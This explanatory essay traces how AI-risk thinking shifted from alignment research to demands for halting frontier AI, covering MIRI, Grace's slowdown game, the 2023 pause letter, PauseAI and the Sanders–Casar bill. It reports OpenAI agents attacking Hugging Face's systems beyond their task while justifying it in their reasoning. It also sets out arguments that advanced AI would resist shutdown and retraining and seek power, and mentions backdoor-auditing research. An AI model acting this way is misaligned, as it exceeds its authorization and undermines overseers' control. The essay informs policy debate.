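# From Alignment Research to Calls to Stop Frontier AI Development

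## The AI risk argument and its first answer, more research

Calls to stop frontier AI development are demands that companies and governments stop building AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. The calls rest on an older argument that people may soon build machines more capable than themselves, fail to control what those machines pursue, and then lose their power over the future or die. For about two decades, most people who accepted this argument took it as a reason to do research, so that whoever built such machines would know how to make them safe. Between 2023 and 2025, some of the best known of them began asking governments to halt development, while others with much the same fears did not.

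### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and what it can do depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned and more than 100 experts helped write, describes how these models are built. In pre-training, the network makes guesses about billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights after mistakes to improve later guesses. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then prepares the model for use. People score its outputs, or automatic checkers do so in fields such as mathematics and programming, and the algorithm shifts the weights toward whatever scored well, a method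 called reinforcement learning. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The calculation this requires is called compute, and many proposals to limit AI set their limits in terms of it.

No one writes a model's goals into it. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the scoring rule, and an algorithm finds weights that score well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, compares this to growing a plant, because a gardener supplies water, light and a trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. A finished model consists of billions of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to understand those numbers, have made some progress. Anthropic's team found that most single units take part in many unrelated concepts at once, developed a way to separate the concepts,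 and identified more than 30 million in one mid-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams, some of them using these tools, found it, though they knew there was something to look for.

The obvious alternative, watching what a model does, works for most faults but badly for deceit. Amodei compares it to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. In April 2025 he hoped that interpretability would "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In December 2025, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why his team at Google DeepMind no longer aimed to understand a model completely and had turned to methods it could check on today's systems. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing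 models was "starting to get really hard" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

### Alignment, and why correction might fail

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and also the research on that problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on it for about twenty years when he published *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster. He set a very low standard for success, which was that a powerful system would leave anyone alive: "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment."

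Misalignment already happens on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to solve a coding benchmark. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, but justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Nobody at OpenAI had asked for this. OpenAI could still respond, and according to Axios it slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security, but the risk argument is about a system for which such a response would come too late.

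*The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, sets out the steps of the argument. Long and difficult tasks need persistence. When an opponent blocks its plan, for example, the chess program Stockfish finds another way to win. A system with that kind of persistence in the wider world would treat people who got in its way like any other obstacle. Switching it off or retraining it toward a different goal would make its current goal less likely to be achieved, so it would favor actions that prevent either, even without a survival instinct. Money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to acquire them whatever its goal.

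This would be a nuisance in a weak system, but it could be irreversible in a superintelligence, an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. MIRI's lower bound for such an AI is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, which comes to about two hundred years of thought a week. Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time an AI is strong enough that nobody could correct a failure of alignment afterwards. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one. Good behavior from a weaker system with no real chance of taking control also gives little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

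Critics dispute each step of the argument. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) gives counterarguments to each version of the case it lists. These include that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people, that greater competence may not beat every form of power, and that corporations are also more capable than any one person but have not disposed of us. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid real-world evidence of deception or power-seeking, only theoretical arguments that some readers found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathized with both groups. The attack on Hugging Face has since given people worried about AI risk a real case of agents acting without authorization, but not of a system that its makers could not stop.

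### Why the case was restated so often

Most of this argument was old by 2022. Grace and Young credit versions of it to authors going back to 2001, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. In the following years, writers produced many restatements, works that set out the AI risk case again in light of deep learning and language models.

Part of the reason is that earlier authors had to reason about hypothetical designs, and now millions of people were talking to chatbots. But the existing literature was also hard to get through. Katja Grace, who had come to the subject through it, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that its early writers had persuaded people without, to her knowledge, producing an accessible account that took less than two hours to read. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky told readers who lacked the basics to find another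 introduction. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, then wrote *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) because Yudkowsky's list was long and focused on open technical problems. Bensinger was also the main writer of *The Problem*, a further attempt at an introduction. MIRI put it on its website in February 2025 and posted it again that August, a month before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

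### Despair without a demand to stop

People who made this argument in 2022 mostly recommended technical research, and several papers written for machine-learning researchers that year ended with a list of things to study. Yudkowsky thought the research was failing, but *AGI Ruin* did not ask the world to stop frontier AI development, which he called for only later.

Item 4 of Yudkowsky's June 2022 list rejects the proposal to "decide not to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with human-like breadth of ability). He argued that chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can. If every powerful developer held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both chips and software came to "complete severe halts" worldwide. He mentioned such a halt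 only as an exception and did not call for it then, but he campaigned for one from his *TIME* op-ed of March 2023 onward.

He thought a "pivotal act" was necessary: the first group with an AGI it could control would have to use it to prevent everyone else from building an uncontrolled one. His example was a machine able to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He said he did not advocate this and meant it only to show how much power would be required. The plan would therefore use a machine to stop others' AI development, but its owners would first have to solve alignment, and he did not expect them to. He wrote that the field was making no real progress and that a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He thought people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that with only one real try the challenge would threaten humanity even if they had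 unlimited time. This probably helps explain why delay appealed to him so little.

Many researchers disagreed with him about how the danger would arrive. One reader who replied to *AGI Ruin* on the Effective Altruism Forum expected abilities to grow gradually, with early evidence of misalignment and smaller disasters well before any system could destroy the world. On that view, no single act has to save everyone. Careful developers need to stay ahead and get better at overseeing their systems, and research helps them do that.

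### Grace's question

In an essay of December 2022, Grace found it odd that people in this community who hoped to design a safe superintelligence before anyone built an unsafe one regarded coordination to slow AI down as hopelessly ambitious. Grace wanted both plans held to the same standard. In the essay, slowing down includes reducing overall speed, shifting effort to less dangerous work, and halting whole categories of work until people can be confident they are safe. Grace tentatively favored trying some of this, but mainly insisted that people think about it.

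The stock reply was that a slowdown in America would hand the race to someone less careful. Grace answered with a small game. Two players each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. In a second version any building destroys everything, and in a third it does so half the time. One player's expected payoffs follow:

| | Arms race | Certain doom | 50% chance of doom |
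|---|---|---|---|
| Build alone | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Hold back while the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the arms race, each player does best to build regardless of what the other does. If doom is certain, building is never the best move, and at a 50% chance of doom the best move is to copy the other player. With these payoffs, the best move changes at a 45% and a 90% chance of doom. Grace made up the numbers, but in the middle range two people with the same estimate of the danger can rightly reach opposite conclusions if they expect different things of their rivals. In a more elaborate model of Grace's, with only a 7% chance of doom from an unaligned AGI and a rival who neglects safety altogether, it is still best to put all one's effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival safer.

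Yudkowsky argued that restraint gains only a little time. Grace replied that a year contains eight billion person-years, in which politics and public opinion can change a good deal. Regulation and public distaste also often delay a technology for much longer than a year or two. Countries that never signed a joint agreement on human cloning, for example, have mostly avoided it.

Yudkowsky, who was close to certain of disaster, had written off an agreement to stop, while Grace, whose level of worry was ordinary, wanted it discussed. By Grace's account, about half of the machine-learning researchers who had answered a recent survey were more pessimistic than Grace, and the survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 to 10%. Grace and Yudkowsky disagreed about what people can agree to do and what a delay is worth.

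### A danger without a remedy

By spring 2023, people were publicly discussing whether to slow AI development. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few were from the leading AI companies. On May 30 the heads of those companies signed a one-sentence statement, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) quotes in full. The statement calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field.

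The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk proposes no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about remedies, and that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. The statement worked very well as a way to make the worry respectable, but it is almost no evidence of support for any particular policy, and people have cited it for opposite ones. MIRI quotes it near the start of an argument for a worldwide ban. A week before it appeared, Altman and two colleagues had proposed cooperation among developers, more technical research and an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

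Research kept its place as the usual answer. In July 2023 OpenAI conceded that its alignment methods would not scale to superintelligence, and announced a new team to find better ones, called Superalignment. It disbanded the team ten months later after a wave of resignations. In 2025 Amodei, who likened AI progress to a bus that people can steer and cannot stop, asked for interpretability work, rules on disclosure and limits on chip exports to China. Experts were still drawing up research agendas in July 2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* appeared. The main documents agree on far more of the danger than of the cure:

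| Date | Author | Document | Remedy asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky | *AGI Ruin* | No halt; an alignment plan, which he finds missing |
| December 2022 | Grace | *Let's think about slowing down AI* | Serious thought about slowing down |
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Open letter | Six-month pause on the largest models |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky | *TIME* op-ed | Worldwide, open-ended shutdown |
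| May 2023 | Altman and colleagues | OpenAI blog post | Cooperation, research, international agency |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Extinction statement | None |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Superalignment announcement | Alignment research |
| February 2025 | MIRI | *The Problem* | Worldwide superintelligence ban, with an off switch first |
| April 2025 | Amodei | *The Urgency of Interpretability* | Interpretability research, disclosure rules, export controls |
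| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Worldwide halt |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None; evidence for policymakers |
| July 2026 | International group of experts | *Singapore Consensus* | Safety research agenda |

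## What a call to stop asks for

The Future of Life Institute's letter and Yudkowsky's *TIME* op-ed appeared within days of each other in March 2023, and both called for a halt to large AI training runs. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, while the op-ed asked for an indefinite one.

Calls to stop differ in what has to stop, which could be training above some amount of compute, all frontier research, or only the building of superintelligence. They also differ in who has to obey, how long the stop lasts, what would end it, and how it would be enforced. The answers tend to depend on each other. For example, someone who wants to stop only superintelligence can ask for a permanent ban without giving up ordinary AI products, while someone who wants to stop all large training runs has to explain when they may start again.

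A pause is a temporary stop with a stated length or a stated condition for resuming. A halt stops frontier development with no end date, until there is justified confidence that it is safe to resume. A superintelligence ban prohibits one kind of system and may allow other AI development to continue. Campaigners and politicians use these words loosely. For example, PauseAI, a protest group, asks for a halt, and the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders presents as a ban also contains a pause. Two related proposals would not stop development right away. Pacing slows the growth of AI capabilities, and an off switch gives governments the legal and technical means to stop development later.

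### Six months above GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute published its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Sanders's staff later reproduced this passage in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), as part of the grounds for a bill.

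More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, nor did Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for too little.

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. In April, Altman said that it lacked technical detail about where to pause and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. In May, he told a Senate committee that OpenAI had no plans to start in the next six months. This was close to what the signatories wanted, but OpenAI was acting for its own reasons and with no outside check. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. No government imposed a moratorium.

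Altman had a point about the detail. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the compute it used, so no other laboratory could know exactly where the line was. The end date was also odd, because the signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody had a method for reaching that standard, and many of the people most worried about alignment expected the work to take far longer. The letter therefore combined the reasoning for a halt with the timetable of a short pause, which may have helped it collect signatures from people who wanted either one.

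### Until someone can show it is safe

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, founded PauseAI that spring. The group wants a treaty with no end date under which all countries stop training the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would have to approve each large training run before it starts and each model before its release. Governments would track sales of advanced chips so that nobody could train a large model in secret. Narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue.

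PauseAI has used several criteria for which systems are powerful enough to count. One is 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Another is a score above 86% on MMLU, an examination covering 57 subjects, which is about what GPT-4 scored. A model can meet one criterion and not the other. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, scored above 88% on MMLU, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that its training took well under 10²⁵ operations. As developers learn to get more from the same compute, a fixed compute limit exempts more and more capable systems, while a fixed test score comes to cover small and ordinary models.

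The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, sets no such line. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep control of it, and until there is "strong public buy-in". They include Hinton and Bengio, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was national security adviser to President Obama.

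Because researchers disagree widely about the danger, a requirement of broad consensus would let a fairly small minority of them keep the prohibition in place. The requirement of public consent is separate from technical safety. People could refuse a perfectly controllable superintelligence because it would take their jobs or their say in government, and the statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence and loss of freedom alongside extinction. Someone who put the chance of extinction at almost zero could still sign it. The signatories did not say who would measure consensus or consent, which countries the prohibition would cover, or who would enforce it. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* covers these matters in much more detail.

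The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted both documents that March in the draft of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The moratorium would limit what laboratories can build next year but leave them free to train whatever they like on the computers they already have.

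### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The bill is the most detailed of these demands and has two parts, which end under different conditions.

Sanders's proposal would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, advanced AI means systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the limit in the 2023 letter, took about twice that, so the two limits are close. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

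The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. These conditions don't require anyone to solve alignment. An administration could end the pause sooner by staffing the department quickly and writing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The safety of later systems would depend on how good the rules were.

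Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill relies on diplomacy and export controls to reach people and companies outside American jurisdiction, and whether that could work is a separate question.

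The case for using criminal law is that companies' own promises are not enough. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outran its safeguards, and similar commitments to stop development that OpenAI and Meta made in 2025. The office claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up its commitment. That is too strong for OpenAI, which slowed its most advanced training after the attack on Hugging Face in July. But each company decides for itself whether its condition for stopping has been met, and Casar told reporters that no other industry works by voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

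Some laboratory employees support the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, told Cappelletti (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026) that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. But some people who want strong regulation oppose the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed the 2023 letter and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he rejects "a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI" as too broad and certain to leave the United States behind.

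Much of the dispute is about what would end the ban. Under the bill, only an act of Congress could lift it, so a laboratory that solved alignment would gain nothing. Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre would let work on narrow tools and systems well below the frontier continue. Developers could build anything with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy only after demonstrating to a capable independent authority, with high assurance, that they could align and control it. This kind of halt gives developers a reason to do alignment research, but it depends on an authority that can judge the result and resist pressure to approve it.

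| Demand | What stops | Who must obey | How long | What ends it | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories | At least six months | The date, ideally with protocols ready | Goodwill, then a government moratorium |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | All countries | No end date | Knowledge of how to build them safely, under democratic control | Treaty, agency, chip tracking |
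| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Unstated | No end date | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Unstated |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Work on systems above 10²⁵ operations | Anyone under US law | Until the condition holds | Department has staff and rules | Prison, forced dissolution |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence and its precursors | Anyone under US law | Permanent | A new act of Congress | Prison, forced dissolution |

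### Does the definition cover models that already exist?

A ban on superintelligence has to define it, and the sponsors have published more than one definition. Under their September 3 summary, a system is superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains" or tasks, if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

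The first test probably covers today's models, though Sanders and Casar did not specify which humans they meant. A current chatbot outperforms the average adult at translation, programming, and law and medical exams, which is surely a broad range of tasks, but it might still fail the test if the comparison is with the best specialist in every field. The words "match" and "or tasks" both make the test easier to meet. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and any system that meets that definition easily meets the summary's test.

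The sponsors seem to have tightened the test before introducing the bill. Stan describes the introduced version as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, while the earlier wording required it only to "match or exceed" that performance in "a broad range" of them. The change probably excludes some models that the earlier wording covered, though the bill still doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat. According to the bill tracker LegisLetter, a 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI, *S. 2938*, singles out systems that can work for long stretches without supervision, equal or surpass people at most kinds of thinking, and might alter themselves to escape human control. A model that did well on tests but could not work alone for long would fall outside that description.

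The Sanders–Casar bill also bans any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and this second ban plainly covers current models. The first characteristic, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), is the "capacity to automate" AI research or to speed it up greatly. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, circumventing restrictions to hack into computers, and a system modifying its own functions. Under the bill, nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

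When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Reason, a libertarian magazine critical of the bill, concludes from these statements that the bill would outlaw what frontier laboratories are building now. Deception is an even easier test to meet, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked.

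Defenders of the bill could say that a trait should count only if it is strong enough that it "could lead to" superintelligence, the bill's general description of precursors, and that a chatbot's white lies would not qualify. Or they could accept that the bill is broad. Casar said in September that AI models were already too powerful to control properly and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that the sponsors expect to find them in existing products. Either answer is coherent, but Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and companies need to know which of their products it covers. Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a company could not safely rely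 on its own lenient reading of the bill.

### One laboratory, three plans

Suppose a laboratory owns an old model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about as many as GPT-4. It wants to fine-tune this model, or train it a little further, to write letters for hospitals, which would add 10²³ operations, or half a percent. It also wants to train a successor with ten times the compute, 2 × 10²⁶ operations. And it wants its newest models to do the research for that successor, choosing, running and interpreting the experiments, while the staff read a weekly report.

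| Demand | Fine-tune the old model? | Train the successor? | Let models run the research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, March 2023 | Yes, if it stays no more powerful than GPT-4 | Not for six months | Yes |
| PauseAI | Unclear | Not without approval | Yes, until a large training run |
| Statement, October 2025 | Yes | Yes, unless it would be a superintelligence | Yes, unless the goal is superintelligence |
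| Sanders–Casar bill | Probably not during the pause | Not during the pause; then with a charter | No, permanently |
| Aguirre's wording | Yes | Only after a demonstration of safety | Yes, until it produces a more powerful system |

The hospital letters are a harder case than they should be. Under the Sanders–Casar pause, the old model already counts as advanced AI because of the operations used to train it years ago, so even a small addition looks like work on a prohibited system. If the old model had needed only 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the laboratory could fine-tune it freely. Whether PauseAI's proposal would allow the work depends on whether fine-tuning counts as training. This matters because reinforcement learning after pre-training can add considerable ability, and a laboratory could use it to pass GPT-4 without starting a large new run. The 2023 letter covered this case, at least in its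 wording, by limiting power rather than size.

Most people who call for a stop have the successor in mind, and their demands differ most on when it could go ahead. The letter would delay it by half a year. PauseAI would delay it until the agency is satisfied, and an open-ended moratorium of the kind MIRI wants would forbid it with no date for resuming. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow it, provided it falls short of superintelligence. The laboratory might not know that in advance, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. A cautious laboratory would therefore have to stop well short of the limit, while an optimistic one could train the model first and argue afterwards about whether it counts as superintelligence.

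Only the Sanders–Casar bill directly forbids the automated research. The letter and PauseAI restrict what a laboratory trains, but not its use of existing models for research. A laboratory could spend the whole stop using those models to search for better algorithms, then resume with a method that made the same compute go further. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is skeptical of talk of an intelligence explosion, wrote on Substack that a closed loop of this kind is a more important and more tractable target for regulation than compute limits or superintelligence. Casar has moved in the same direction. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Such a rule could allow the hospital letters, and it would allow the successor as long as people did enough of the research.

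It is hard to say how much automation is enough, because laboratories hand over research gradually. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports Anthropic's figure that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Narayanan expects people to remain essential for the parts of the work that are hard to specify, even if AI does every task that anyone can write down. If he is right, a laboratory could automate nearly all its research tasks without closing the loop. The sponsors, however, considered research already automated by September.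 An engineer reading "capacity to automate" could not tell whether the offense began at 1%, at 26% or at some higher figure not yet reached.

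## How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute came to call for a shutdown

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked for a technical solution to AI alignment for about twenty years before it asked anyone to stop building AI. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) that the research he had been most excited about since 2017 had "largely failed". That project had tried to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without using gradient descent, the weight-adjusting method behind today's models. MIRI kept most of the work secret, so outsiders cannot judge how close it came to succeeding. Soares did not know whether the project failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it.

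Soares and Yudkowsky gave up partly because the work was going too slowly. They thought alignment research had to succeed before AGI arrived, and that a project too slow to do so should be replaced by one with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. MIRI considered hosting a wider range of research, committing to an entirely new approach, or carrying ideas from the old project into later ones. These were all research options, and MIRI did not propose trying to delay AGI.

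The institute had reversed itself before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. He concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and writing up its views. In a post on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, "or even try very hard". In June he published *AGI Ruin*, in which he rejected the idea of simply deciding not to build AGI. MIRI's leaders therefore expected extinction before they called for a halt, so their estimate of the danger cannot fully explain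 what they did next.

### The op-ed in *TIME*

TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed on March 29, 2023. He wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, but he had not signed because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. The signatories were concerned with AI that competes with humans, while he was concerned with what happens once AI is smarter than humans, and he thought a laboratory might cross that line without noticing. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half that long.

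Yudkowsky also thought the laboratories had no workable plan. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. Many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept going because each believed that others would carry on if they quit. Yudkowsky asked the rest of humanity to step in and solve this problem for the industry. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard about extinction risk, they often replied that maybe nobody should build AGI, and this gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

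Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down all the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved, which avoids the main weakness of a fixed limit such as the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders–Casar bill. Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt AI trained only to solve biology problems, and not on internet text, but he was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated anything.

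The passage on enforcement was the most controversial. Under its proposal, governments would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. They would treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and the nuclear powers in the agreement would accept some risk of such an exchange.

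On March 30 he answered people who had described the article as a call for violence. He argued that all law and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that he had been frank about what his proposal could require so that honest opponents could say it was too much. But he distinguished the lawful force of states from unlawful violence. On March 31 he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He said he meant that governments should be ready to destroy such a datacenter even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them, and that they should announce this well in advance so that nobody misjudged them. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

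Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that a threat to strike a country that had not signed would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader pointed out that Israel had nuclear weapons and Iraq did not, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia. Another thought that once the major powers had agreed, smaller countries would probably give way to diplomacy or sanctions. Osirak is a fair precedent for threatening a small country but a poor one for threatening a nuclear power. Yudkowsky needed the threat to work against nuclear powers too, because he thought a plan that required every country to join voluntarily was impossible. A third reader said the proposal made sense for someone who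 was 99% sure of doom but was insane for someone who, like most experts, put the chance below 20%.

He did not expect governments to adopt it. He called it a last resort after twenty years of trying to create better options, and wrote that he expected everyone to die. The op-ed called for something close to the worldwide stop that *AGI Ruin* had mentioned only as an exception. His opinion of what a halt would require had hardly changed in the nine months between the two, but he had become willing to demand one.

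### Less hope in research, slightly more in politics

MIRI as an institution followed during 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that autumn, explained the change in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024. The first objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until people understood such systems far better, with justified confidence, and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or careless people. Public communication would serve that objective, and alignment research would continue, probably with a lower priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, discussed governments agreeing to "hit the brakes" on frontier development "for a very long time".

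Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful about a technical solution and more hopeful about governments. He saw little relevant technical progress anywhere, including at MIRI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, and made it more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. MIRI polled most of its researchers in fall 2023, and their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, much less than the thirty or more that Yudkowsky thought safety might need. The mean was 14.6 years, because one of them said 52.

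The evidence about politics came mostly from how people had responded to MIRI and to other public warnings. Yudkowsky's op-ed had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and a podcast interview with him in February had been better received than MIRI expected. Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement. Bourgon had attended a Senate forum where senators and their staff listened and took notes. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster.

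This is good evidence that powerful people had started to listen, but much weaker evidence that they would stop anything. Page views include readers who were appalled, and the extinction statement included no particular policy. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum sent the op-ed to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought that if experts feared it, the world should slow down drastically. Another wanted safeguards and found the article overwrought. Neither reaction amounts to support for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Bourgon was also cautious. He said the situation looked "a little less bleak" to MIRI than a year earlier, and he thought that early work on laws and precedents might prove useful later, for example after a major AI disaster that humanity survived.

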